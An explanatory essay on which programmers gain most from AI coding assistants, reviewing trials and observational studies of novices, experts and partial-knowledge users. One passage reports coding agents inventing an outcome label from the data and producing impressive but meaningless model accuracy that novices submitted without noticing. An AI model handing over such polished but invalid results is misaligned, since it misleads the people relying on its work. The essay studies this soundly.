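# Whether AI coding tools help most those who lack expert knowledge, and who gets the productivity gains

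## The claim and the kinds of knowledge it concerns

AI coding assistants write, edit or explain computer code. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and since 2022 they have become an ordinary part of professional programming. Programmers and researchers disagree about whom the assistants help most. The answer matters for what new programmers should learn, whom firms hire and how much they pay.

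A developer might have maintained the same invoicing software for five years. When a customer reports a wrong discount, she knows at once which of several hundred files contains the fault, and that an odd-looking line in that file exists because one large client insists on an old rounding rule. An assistant can type the correction, but she has to explain the rounding rule first and check the result against it afterwards. The same day, her manager asks for a chart of late payments. The finance team works in R, a statistical programming language she has never used. Without help, she would spend the afternoon with a manual. An assistant can produce a script in a minute or two, and she can tell from the chart whether it is roughly right.

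The claim is that AI coding assistants help most when the user lacks expert knowledge of a language, a framework (a ready-made structure for building programs), a codebase or a subject, and least when the user has mastered it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in July 2025 that AI coding does best with unfamiliar work and where it makes up for missing skill. He was responding to a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers worked on projects they had maintained for years.

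In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, described both sides of the contrast from his own work. He had just spent about a month writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, and had found AI agents "not net useful" for it. The code deliberately departed from common practice. For example, he had written his own routine to synchronize eight graphics processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. But he found the models very useful when he rewrote one piece of the project in Rust, a language fairly new to him. He already had a Python version that he understood fully, and tests that would catch mistakes.

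This is one programmer's impression of the tools of that autumn, and it has two possible explanations. Karpathy knew nanochat well and Rust poorly, which fits the claim. But he also pointed out that agents do well on code that is common on the internet, as Rust is, and that nanochat resembles little else. Code that a developer has shaped for years tends to be unusual, while a language new to that developer may be common in the model's training data. A gain that seems to come from the user's lack of knowledge may therefore come partly from how ordinary the task is.

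The claim has two main rivals. The first is that beginners gain most. Kent Beck, the creator of Extreme Programming, comes close to this view in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* (December 2025), where he argues that an assistant helps junior developers become productive sooner by sparing them much of their searching. The second is that experts gain most, because the tools "amplify existing expertise", as Willison (2025) writes in *Vibe engineering*. Karpathy has since moved some way towards Willison's position. In remarks reproduced in Briefly's *The guy who coined vibe coding says AI is making programming 'unrecognizable'*, he said that agents had begun to work only since December, and that at the top level deep technical expertise "may be even more of a multiplier than before".

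### Four kinds of knowledge

People on all sides of this argument use "expert" and "beginner" loosely. Mowshowitz's version of the claim combines unfamiliar work and missing skill, which can occur separately. The invoicing developer is a skilled programmer who is unfamiliar with R. A first-year student lacks both skill and familiarity. It helps to separate four kinds of knowledge.

General experience is how long or how well someone has programmed, whatever the language or project. It includes habits such as breaking a problem into parts, deciding what to test and noticing early that a design will cause trouble. The economic model of AI-assisted programming in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) includes a similar ability to specify, decompose and verify a task, and assumes that it carries over between languages. Years of work are only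 a rough measure of general experience. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (Baltes and Diehl, 2018) cites psychological research showing that, after the first two years, length of experience is only weakly related to job performance.

Language or framework knowledge is command of a particular programming language, library or framework. Baltes and Diehl observe that an excellent Java programmer is not automatically an excellent Haskell programmer. For one of their samples, they sought out very experienced developers, most of them in their late fifties or older, and received 86 usable answers. The median respondent had programmed for 35 years but had used Java for only a year and a half. On a scale from 1 (novice) to 6 (expert), the median self-rating was 5 for programming in general and 2 for Java. Many studies of coding assistants would classify these people as senior, which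 would be misleading for a Java task.

Codebase familiarity is knowledge of one particular body of code, including its unwritten rules. In the classic account, *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main aim of programming is to build the programmers' theory of how the program solves the problem, and that producing the program text is secondary. He described a large system whose customers had their own programmers, full documentation and guidance from the producer's staff. Those programmers still regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's own installation programmers could easily resolve. The rounding rule in the invoicing software is this kind of knowledge. An assistant can read every line of the code and still have no way to learn why a line is there, unless somebody recorded the reason.

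Domain knowledge is an understanding of the subject the software is for, such as accounting, law or medicine. It has long been scarce among programmers. *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, based on interviews with staff from 17 large projects, lists the "thin spread of application domain knowledge" as one of three problems that affected productivity and quality. An accountant who has never programmed has plenty of domain knowledge for an invoicing system but none of the other three kinds.

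The same person can be an expert in one of these kinds of knowledge and a novice in another. When the invoicing developer writes her R script, she has years of general experience and knows the domain, including what a late payment is and which customers have special terms, but she is new to R. Codebase familiarity hardly matters, because the script starts from an empty file. If she then takes a job at a hospital that uses Python, the language of her old invoicing system, she knows the language but is new to the codebase and the domain.

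The two tasks in the opening contrast therefore differ in both language and codebase, with a large old codebase in one and none in the other, so we can't tell which difference produced a large gain on the R script. These distinctions also mean that the rival views conflict less. "Experts gain most" is usually a claim about general experience, while "people gain most on unfamiliar ground" is usually about languages and codebases. Both could be true of a veteran working in a language she has never used. Beck, whose post on juniors appeared above, makes a related suggestion on his website, that AI assistance lowers the value of language expertise and raises the value of vision, strategy and the ability to break down a task.

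A person can also lack expert knowledge and still know something about the subject. Karpathy could not write Rust fluently, but he could tell whether the Rust code did the same thing as his Python code. Such partial knowledge, enough to judge an answer but not to produce it quickly unaided, may matter more than mastery or ignorance.

Researchers seldom observe all four kinds of knowledge directly, so they use what their data contain, such as job titles, years with an employer, or past activity. Quispe and Xu, for example, count a language as new to a developer if it does not appear in her public contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub from January 2024 onwards. This is reasonable given the data, but it treats someone who used Rust privately at work, or who last published Rust code in 2022, as a newcomer.

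### The tools and the work they enter

Assistants differ in how much of the work they take over. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations. Autocomplete, such as GitHub Copilot at its launch in June 2022, suggests the next lines while the developer types. She accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion, and still decides how the program is structured. Supervised agents, which came into wide use from early 2025, take instructions in ordinary language. They read and edit files, run the code, check the errors and try again while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents take a larger assignment, such as a new feature, and return finished work for her to inspect. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, so the line between the last two generations is blurred. Chatbots, from which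 developers copied code by hand, came between autocomplete and agents.

Quispe and Xu instead distinguish mainly between tools that propose text and tools that operate the computer. This affects who benefits, because someone who accepts an autocomplete suggestion still has to place it, run it and fix it, which takes some grasp of the language, while someone who hands a task to an agent has to say what she wants and recognise whether she got it. The most extreme case is vibe coding, a term Karpathy coined in February 2025. Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) defines it as building software by prompting a model, trying out the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. People who cannot program can do this, though Fowler warns that the results often have problems with correctness and security, and recommends it for disposable software with few users.

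Writing code is only one stage in making software, and studies measure different stages. When the invoicing developer repairs the discount, she works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where her changes don't affect anyone else. She groups related changes into a commit, a labelled unit that she or a colleague can later undo. When she thinks the repair is complete, she opens a pull request, a request to add her commits to the main branch, which is the shared version of the code. A colleague reviews the pull request, may ask for corrections, and then merges it. The project's repository stores all of this code and its history. From time to time the team packages the repository into a release, a numbered version that customers can install.

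Demirer and colleagues treat this sequence as a chain. Lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. Each link needs some human effort. Economists call the share of a gain at one stage that survives to a later one "pass-through". If an assistant doubles the number of commits but reviewers have no more time than before, the number of commits that reach customers may not double.

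### What counts as a gain

The gain from an AI coding tool is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is a person's result with the tool and Y₀ is the same person's result without it. (For time spent, the gain is Y₀ − Y₁, since less is better.) A person can therefore do well with the tool and still gain little from it. Suppose an R specialist takes 20 minutes to make the chart of late payments without an assistant and 15 minutes with one, while the invoicing developer takes four hours without an assistant and 30 minutes with one. The specialist still finishes in half the developer's time, but the developer saves three and a half hours and the specialist saves five minutes. A survey that recorded only who did best with the tool would wrongly suggest that specialists benefit most.

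Who gains more also depends on whether savings are measured in minutes or as a share of the original time. Suppose a better assistant brings the specialist down to two minutes while the developer still needs 30. The specialist now saves nine tenths of her time and the developer seven eighths, but the developer saves almost twelve times as many minutes. Neither measure is much use for someone who could never have made the chart alone, because there is no unaided time to subtract from. The meaning of "without the tool" can also change. Quispe and Xu stress that developers who took up Claude Code in 2025 already had chatbots and autocomplete, so the comparison in their data is between an agent and those older tools.

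Nobody can observe Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person doing the same task for the first time. An observational study compares people who chose to use an assistant with people who did not, or with their own earlier work, and that choice can distort the answer. Quispe and Xu give an example of this selection effect. A developer who decides to publish a Rust program may install an agent because she does not know Rust. Her first use of the agent then coincides with her first Rust code, so the agent seems to have caused a project she had already decided on.

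Demirer and colleagues try to limit the bias that comes from people choosing when to adopt AI tools. They match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active over the preceding twelve weeks. They take that developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who show no sign of using AI today use it privately. They also run the same analysis on coding tools without AI. If activity jumped just as much after people adopted those, the method would be picking up bursts of enthusiasm. These checks help, but they cannot fully rule out that people adopt a tool when they have a new project for it.

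A randomised trial lets chance decide who gets the tool, or for which tasks. On average the two groups then differ only in access to the assistant, so the difference in their results estimates the average gain. But trials take months to run and publish, and one that tested the autocomplete of 2022 is weak evidence about an agent of late 2026 that can work for hours on its own. Trials also don't randomise expertise, so when one shows a larger gain for juniors than for seniors, that comparison is still observational. Juniors may also have easier tasks or be more willing to try the tool. An experimenter can get closer to testing the claim by giving the same developer some tasks in code she maintains and others in a language new to her, and tossing a coin before each one to decide whether she may use the assistant.

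## The case that less experienced developers gain most

Suppose the invoicing company hires a graduate to work beside the developer who has maintained its software for five years. He spends much of his first months finding out things she already knows, such as how to convert a date from one format to another, which library produces PDF files, or why a test fails when the code looks right. He asks her, searches the web, or tries one thing after another. An AI assistant can answer most of these questions in seconds. This saves him more time than it saves her, because she seldom has to ask them.

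The view that beginners gain most generalises from cases like this. Companies train language models on the recorded work of many people, including skilled ones, so an assistant can pass on to anyone what good workers already know. More of that knowledge is new to people who know less. If the gains arise this way, the tools should narrow the productivity gap between weaker and stronger workers, an effect called skill compression. Earlier waves of information technology mostly favoured skilled and educated workers instead.

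### Evidence from customer support

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from outside programming. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support staff at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat, often about payroll or account access. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Based on the conversation, it suggested links to internal documents and replies that staff could send, edit or ignore.

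The supplier designed this tool to spread the habits of the best workers. It trained the model further on past chats, labelled by whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents, for instance, ask more questions before they propose a solution, so they don't spend half an hour solving the wrong problem.

The company could train only a few agents a week to use the tool, so members of the same team got it in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change among agents without it, adjusting for the season and time in the job. Managers chose who went first instead of assigning the tool at random, and the agents they chose were already somewhat better than the rest. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, which gave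 similar results, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the agents given the tool with everyone else.

On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The weakest fifth, ranked on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more. The strongest fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Time in the job had a similar effect even after the researchers allowed for skill. Agents in their first month gained most and those with more than a year gained nothing measurable. Agents who had the tool for two months after joining did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six. (The figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices, which still circulate, come from the 2023 working-paper version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.)

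A pattern like this could arise by chance, because agents who had a bad month just before they got the tool would have recovered anyway, and their recovery would look like a large gain for weaker agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds over time and found that it rose in all three, whereas a return to the average alone would have lowered the top third's output.

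They also looked for signs that knowledge had spread from the best workers to the rest. After the tool arrived, the wording of weaker agents' chats changed more than that of strong agents, and the two groups' chats became more alike. Stronger evidence comes from occasional outages, when the software stopped making suggestions. Agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, mainly those who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, but they suggest that some agents had learned something and were not just copying.

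Among topics that were equally common overall, the tool shortened chats by 15% on those an agent rarely handled and by 10% on those the agent handled most often. Experienced agents also have topics they rarely handle, so this result supports the claim that AI tools help most with unfamiliar work as much as it supports the claim that they help beginners most.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested the idea again with proper randomisation. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 chat agents, all with less than a year in the job, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Customer ratings rose most for the agents whose ratings had been lowest. In the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. These agents handle several chats at once, and the top performers who used the tool left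 each customer waiting longer between messages. The gap between the strongest and weakest agents narrowed partly because the strongest got worse.

It is unclear how far this carries over to programming. The support tool learned from the best workers in the same company, doing the same job. GitHub Copilot, the autocomplete tool in the main coding trials, learned from public code on GitHub. It can supply general programming knowledge, such as the usual way to read a file in Python, but it was not trained on what the invoicing developer knows about her own system. By this mechanism, a beginner should catch up quickly in language knowledge and the routine parts of general experience, and much more slowly in codebase familiarity.

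### The coding trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), the earliest controlled trial with professional programmers, is now mainly of historical interest. It randomly assigned 95 freelancers, hired in May and June 2022, to work with or without Copilot. Each had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests, and faster work earned more pay. The control group could search the web. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161 minutes, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

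In a trial of GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues, less experienced programmers saved more time. Each additional year of experience went with a saving about eight minutes smaller, but this result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06, meaning that a pattern this strong would turn up about six times in a hundred if experience made no difference). There was stronger evidence that people aged 25 to 44 saved more, and so did people who coded for more hours a day, which is not typical of beginners. Preferring Java or Python made no detectable difference. The researchers tested eight characteristics on 70 people, so some of the findings could be due to chance. The trial also included few novices, because it advertised for "experienced JavaScript engineers" and its participants had six years of coding experience on average. Three of the four researchers worked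 for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studies developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than a toy task. It analyses experiments that three companies ran in 2022 and 2023 with Copilot, which was then still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose which developers could use it, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which teams got it first. The combined data cover 4,867 developers, and the main measure of output is the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

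Two weeks into the Microsoft experiment, only 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot had signed up, and it took two reminder emails in February 2023 to bring the figure above 40%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the gain for developers who adopted the tool because of the invitation, by dividing the difference in output between invited and uninvited developers by the difference in take-up. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invitation raised pull requests by about 4%. Fewer than a fifth of those invited had adopted the tool in an average week, so the estimated gain was about 22% per adopter. For their main estimate, they gave more weight to the weeks in which take-up differed most between the two groups.

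The combined estimate was 26% more pull requests with Copilot, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment, begun in April 2023, after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Developers in that experiment completed fewer pull requests with Copilot, though the margin of error was very large. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

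Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so all the study's evidence on juniors comes from about 1,500 developers at one firm. Cui and colleagues split them at the median by time at Microsoft (the median was somewhere between two and four years) and, separately, by pull requests before the experiment. They also divided them by job level into junior and senior. The figures below are gains per adopter.

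| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds (test compilations of the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter vs longer time at the company | 39% vs 13% (p = 0.21) | 27% vs 8% (p = 0.28) | 35% vs 9% (p = 0.26) |
| Junior vs senior job level | 40% vs 7% (p = 0.13) | 21% vs 16% (p = 0.77) | 29% vs 13% (p = 0.47) |
| Lower vs higher earlier output | 33% vs 24% (p = 0.65) | 28% vs 14% (p = 0.38) | 30% vs 18% (p = 0.55) |

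The less experienced or less productive group gained more in all nine comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The comparisons are not independent, because they divide the same developers in overlapping ways and a developer who opens more pull requests usually makes more commits too. In the first cell, a gap of 26 points with p = 0.21 implies a standard error of about 21 points, so the data are compatible with newer developers gaining over 60 points more than their colleagues or somewhat less than them. Cui and colleagues summarise the gains as 27% to 39% for newer developers and 8% to 13% for longer-serving ones. Those ranges cover the estimates for the three measures of output, and the margins of error are much wider.

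### Using the tool more, or gaining more from each use

Juniors may show a larger effect for two quite different reasons. They may be more willing to use the tool, or each use may help them more. Suppose that everyone who adopts an assistant produces 25% more, and that 80% of juniors and 40% of seniors adopt it. Then the company will see its juniors' output rise by 20% and its seniors' by 10%, although the tool is equally good for both. In general,

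effect of offering the tool = share who adopt it × gain per adopter,

provided that the offer does nothing for those who ignore it. If the difference lies in adoption, a firm could raise its seniors' output by persuading them to try the tool. If it lies in the gain per use, persuasion won't help, and seniors who leave the tool alone may be showing good judgment.

Newer developers at Microsoft adopted Copilot more. By spring 2024, when the data end, 82% of those with shorter service had tried it, against 72% of the others. The gap between junior and senior levels was about five points. These gaps are too small to matter much. If every adopter gained 26%, a ten-point difference in adoption would produce a difference in output of less than three points. Newer developers were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month. This affects the table because Cui and colleagues counted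 anyone who had ever tried the tool as an adopter. Some longer-serving developers tried it once and dropped it, and their unchanged output lowers their group's figure.

An appendix to the paper also gives the effect of the invitation alone, and the differences are highly significant. Pull requests rose by 15% among newer developers with an invitation and fell by 5% among longer-serving ones. These numbers are weak evidence that juniors benefit, because they don't fit the rest of the study. With take-up below a fifth in the average week, a 15% rise among everyone invited would require adopters to gain about 80%, roughly twice the estimate in the table. An email that most senior developers ignored also can't plausibly have reduced their output. The two groups' output may already have been following different trends. New hires tend to speed up in their first years while senior developers drift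 towards managing, and an estimate that does not give each group its own trend will count this difference as an effect of the tool.

In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They compared 335 programmers in two departments that received CodeFuse, the company's own coding model, in September 2023 with similar programmers in departments that had not heard of it. Access raised the number of lines of code by 55% on average. The rise was 67% for juniors, meaning those with a year of work experience or less, and positive but not statistically significant for everyone else. Seniors asked the tool for help about 70% less often than juniors did. When they did ask, they accepted its suggestions about as often as juniors, between 15% and 20% of the time, and spent about as long reading them.

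Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that seniors gained less because they used the tool less, not because it was less useful to them. The evidence doesn't settle this. Seniors presumably asked for help where they expected it to be worth the trouble, so equal acceptance on those requests is weak evidence about the many tasks for which they didn't ask. An accepted suggestion might also save a junior a quarter of an hour of searching but a senior only ten seconds of typing. In addition, Ant Group did not assign programmers at random, and CodeFuse wrote only about a third of the extra code. Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the rest to time saved, but it could partly reflect other differences between the departments.

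Using AI more does not guarantee a larger gain. At Alibaba, newer and lower-rated agents used the assistant more and benefited more from access to it. But in a study of programmers summarised in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers, and only the experienced programmers became more productive.

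### Objections and replies

The tools in all the coding trials are out of date, and an agent of late 2026 can carry out the whole JavaScript task by itself. Defenders of the view can argue that beginners should now gain even more, because a better tool has more knowledge to pass on. Average gains have grown. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete raised commits by 40% and that the cumulative rise reached 180% with autonomous agents. But better tools may also help experts more. In the support study, the top support workers gained nothing because the tool had learned from people like them and had little to teach them. A model that knows more than the best person on a team can help her too, so the gap between her and a beginner may not narrow. The prediction that skill gaps will shrink depends on the tool being about as good as a strong worker, and no better.

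Pull requests and commits are also imperfect measures of output, as they are in every study of this kind. Cui and colleagues reply that what counts as one pull request stays fairly stable within a company, and that they compare each developer with his or her own earlier record. At Microsoft they found no sign that quality suffered, and reviewers approved about 10% more of the work that adopters submitted, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. These replies support the estimate of the average gain better than they support the comparison between juniors and seniors. Juniors' pull requests contain a different kind of work, perhaps small repairs where a senior would redesign a module, and seniors do a good deal of work that isn't counted, such as reviewing juniors' code. Neither the 40% rise for juniors nor the 7% rise for seniors measures how much useful software the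 company gained.

The choice of tasks may also favour beginners. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. They also warn that some of the novices' gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's output unchanged. Everyone's work then looks alike because the same model did it, and nobody has learned anything. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the support company, where agents kept part of their gain during outages of the AI tool. None of the coding trials included a comparable test.

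The biggest problem for this view is that the studies measure inexperience differently. Peng and colleagues counted years of programming, Gambacorta and colleagues counted years of work, and the Microsoft figures use time at the company. A developer who joined Microsoft recently may be a graduate, or may have written software elsewhere for twenty years and be new only to Microsoft's code and ways of working. If the second kind accounts for much of the 39%, the finding is about codebase familiarity and is weak evidence about beginners. The split by job level comes closer to measuring general experience, but junior developers also tend to be recent arrivals, and the published figures don't separate the two. The graduate at the invoicing company lacks both kinds of knowledge, while a veteran who joined the same week lacks only knowledge of the codebase and can tell much sooner when the assistant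 is wrong.

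## The case that partial knowledge brings the largest gain

The veteran who joined the invoicing company in the same week as the graduate knows Python well but hardly knows the company's code. If partial knowledge brings the largest gain, an AI assistant should help the veteran more than it helps either the graduate or the developer who has maintained the system for five years.

On this view, AI coding assistants help people without expert knowledge most, but only if they know enough to check the work. Below that level of knowledge, the gain shrinks.

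### Where the time goes

A programmer has to find out how to do a task, write the code, and check that it works. If these take F, W and C minutes, the unaided time is F + W + C. An assistant shortens the finding out and the writing, sometimes to almost nothing, but it also creates work. The user has to write a prompt and wait for the answer (P minutes), read and test the result (V), and repair what is wrong (R). Some faults get past the reader anyway. If q is the chance of missing a fault and L is the time it costs later, missed faults add q × L minutes on average. The assistant therefore saves time when

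F + W + C > P + V + R + q × L.

For an expert, F, the time spent finding out what to do, is close to zero, so a tool can save little of it. For a complete newcomer F is large, but so is q, the chance that a fault gets through. The argument is that q falls sooner than F as people learn, because they can usually recognise a right answer well before they can produce one. Someone who reads French comfortably may still struggle to write a letter in it. There should then be a middle stage where finding out still takes a long time but few faults get through.

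In an invented example, the three people at the invoicing company each get the same task, adding a late-payment fee to the invoices. A weak assistant writes plausible code that often breaks the company's unwritten rules, and a strong one rarely breaks them. Where the table gives a sum, the first number is for prompting and the second is for reading and testing. The third is for repair, except for the graduate, who notices nothing wrong and so repairs nothing. He may instead miss a fault that takes 350 minutes to trace and correct once the invoices have gone out.

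| Invented figures, in minutes | Developer (expert) | Veteran (partial knowledge) | Graduate (newcomer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| Weak assistant | 10 + 35 + 25 = 70 | 10 + 45 + 25 = 80 | 20 + 30 + 0.6 × 350 = 260 |
| Change | 17% longer | 47% shorter | 13% shorter |
| Strong assistant | 20 | 35 | 15 + 15 + 0.3 × 350 = 135 |
| Change | 67% shorter | 77% shorter | 55% shorter |

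With the weak assistant, the veteran gains most in both percentage terms and minutes, saving 70 minutes while the graduate saves 40 and the developer loses 10. With the strong assistant, the veteran still has the largest percentage saving, followed by the developer, but the graduate saves the most time: 165 minutes, compared with 115 for the veteran and 40 for the developer.

The example also depends heavily on the graduate's chance of missing a fault. With the weak assistant, he would save as many minutes as the veteran if that chance were 51% instead of 60%, and the same percentage of his time if it were 31%. The table also leaves out any hidden mistakes he makes when he works alone, which is generous to him. If he made them one time in five, his unaided time would rise to 370 minutes, and the weak assistant would save him 110 minutes, more than it saves the veteran. If an assistant were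 reliable enough for everyone to finish in 15 minutes with no missed faults, it would save the developer 75% of the time, the veteran 90% and the graduate 95%. So partial knowledge brings an advantage only while the assistant makes mistakes that a knowledgeable reader would catch.

The measured gain also depends on whether a study includes the time spent on repairs. With the weak assistant, the graduate hands in his work after 50 minutes instead of 300, an apparent saving of 83%. A study that counts completed pull requests, as the Microsoft experiment did, would record a gain close to that unless a reviewer caught the fault. Some of the evidence that beginners gain most could therefore be accurate about output but overstate their gain because it leaves out repair time.

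### Acceleration and exploration

The observation behind this argument dates from the tools' early days. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use an early version of Copilot on tasks in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java. They concluded that people used it in two ways. In acceleration mode, the programmer already knows the next step and uses the tool to type it faster. In exploration mode, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses the tool to find a starting point, an unfamiliar function or a choice of approaches.

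In the time model, acceleration mainly saves writing time. Exploration saves time spent finding things out but adds prompting and reading, because people wrote out their requests as comments, compared several suggestions and looked things up in the documentation. Participants spent about 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating in total. Those who used the language professionally spent a larger share of their time accelerating. But when a task required an unfamiliar library, such as one for network connections or plotting charts, participants mostly explored, however well they knew the language.

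Some cases match the argument closely. One participant, who used Java only occasionally, had forgotten how to declare a data structure. Copilot suggested a block of code that included the declaration, and the participant copied only that line. By contrast, three participants, all of whom used their programming language professionally, had switched Copilot off before the study because its suggestions distracted them.

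Barke and colleagues had no group working without Copilot, so they could show how people used the tool but not how much time it saved. They also excluded anyone who had never used the language in question, so the study included few people with the least knowledge. Agents now do most of the typing whether or not the user knows the next step, so the gain from faster typing matters less than it did in 2022. Whether the user knows the next step still matters, because it determines how much they have to learn from the agent's output before trusting it.

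### Faults that newcomers miss

One of the least experienced participants in that study was an undergraduate who used Rust occasionally. Copilot suggested code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The student could not find the bug, spent a long time adding code for an unrelated operation, and did not finish the task.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) deliberately set a similar trap with a much more capable tool. They asked 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record whether anyone had left, and the written brief stated this. An agent given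 only the brief tends to invent a "left the company" label from some of the columns, then train a model to predict the label from those same columns. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more is meaningless, because the model has only rediscovered the rule that produced the label.

Fifteen participants handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models had this fault. Data-science experts more often divided the problem into parts, questioned the assumptions and steered the agent. Novices more often left the important decisions to the agent and had trouble judging the result. People who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were more likely to hand in something invalid, while the experts tended to finish less. In the time model, the experts accepted a higher V in exchange for a lower q.

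This is good evidence that a polished result can hide an error from people who lack the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence about who gains. Ma and colleagues had no group without the agent, and they present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They also chose a task because the agent's default answer to it is wrong. On routine work, where the default answer is usually right, a newcomer would miss far fewer faults, and the invented figure of 60% would be much too high.

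*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025), a theoretical paper, takes the point about judgment further, arguing that the ability to evaluate output is the critical bottleneck and that skill at prompting cannot make up for its absence. Even if that is right, experts need not gain most, because better judgment helps only until the user can catch the errors the assistant actually makes. Beyond that point, more expertise mostly reduces the time the task would take without the assistant, which leaves less time to save. This fits Anthropic's finding that most of the rise in users' success comes between novice and intermediate level.

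A more serious difficulty is that people can check code without understanding it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) had participants use Copilot to change code other people had written, and success at the task was not a reliable sign that a participant understood the code. Some may have done well by describing the behaviour they wanted, letting Copilot find the relevant files, and running automated tests. In languages such as Rust, the compiler also rejects many mistakes before the program runs, and several participants in Barke and colleagues' study relied on this. Good tests lower q for everyone, including newcomers. But whoever writes the tests has to know what the program should do. A test for the late-payment fee, for example, is useful only if its author knows which clients are exempt.

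AI-written code may also be easier to change later than the invented example implies. In the experiment in *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers working without AI extended code that others had written with or without an assistant. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the code written without AI. That gap was well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no sign that AI-assisted code takes longer to extend, though it could easily have missed a modest slowdown.

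### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best evidence about experts comes from the METR trial that Mowshowitz was commenting on in July 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old, had more than a million lines of code on average, and had high standards for contributions.

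Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, mostly small enough to finish within two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in the spring of 2025. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent, including on corrections after review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

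The developers defined every issue before the coin toss, so nobody could appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into more pull requests. This is an advantage over the experiments that count output.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log T̂ + error,

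where T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and T̂ is the developer's own earlier estimate of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1. The estimate T̂ is there to adjust for difficulty. By chance, the issues in the AI group looked slightly harder from the start, and a plain comparison of averages gives an increase of 34%. After the adjustment, issues took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%, so the trial is good evidence of some slowdown but leaves its size very uncertain.

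Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The developers as a group had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who received a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The time model doesn't easily explain why experts lose time with AI, since a developer who expects a tool to slow her down can write the code herself. Becker and colleagues think much of the loss comes from developers overestimating the tool and so using it where they shouldn't. They also mention that some developers found the work took less effort with AI and may have accepted a slower pace in return. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

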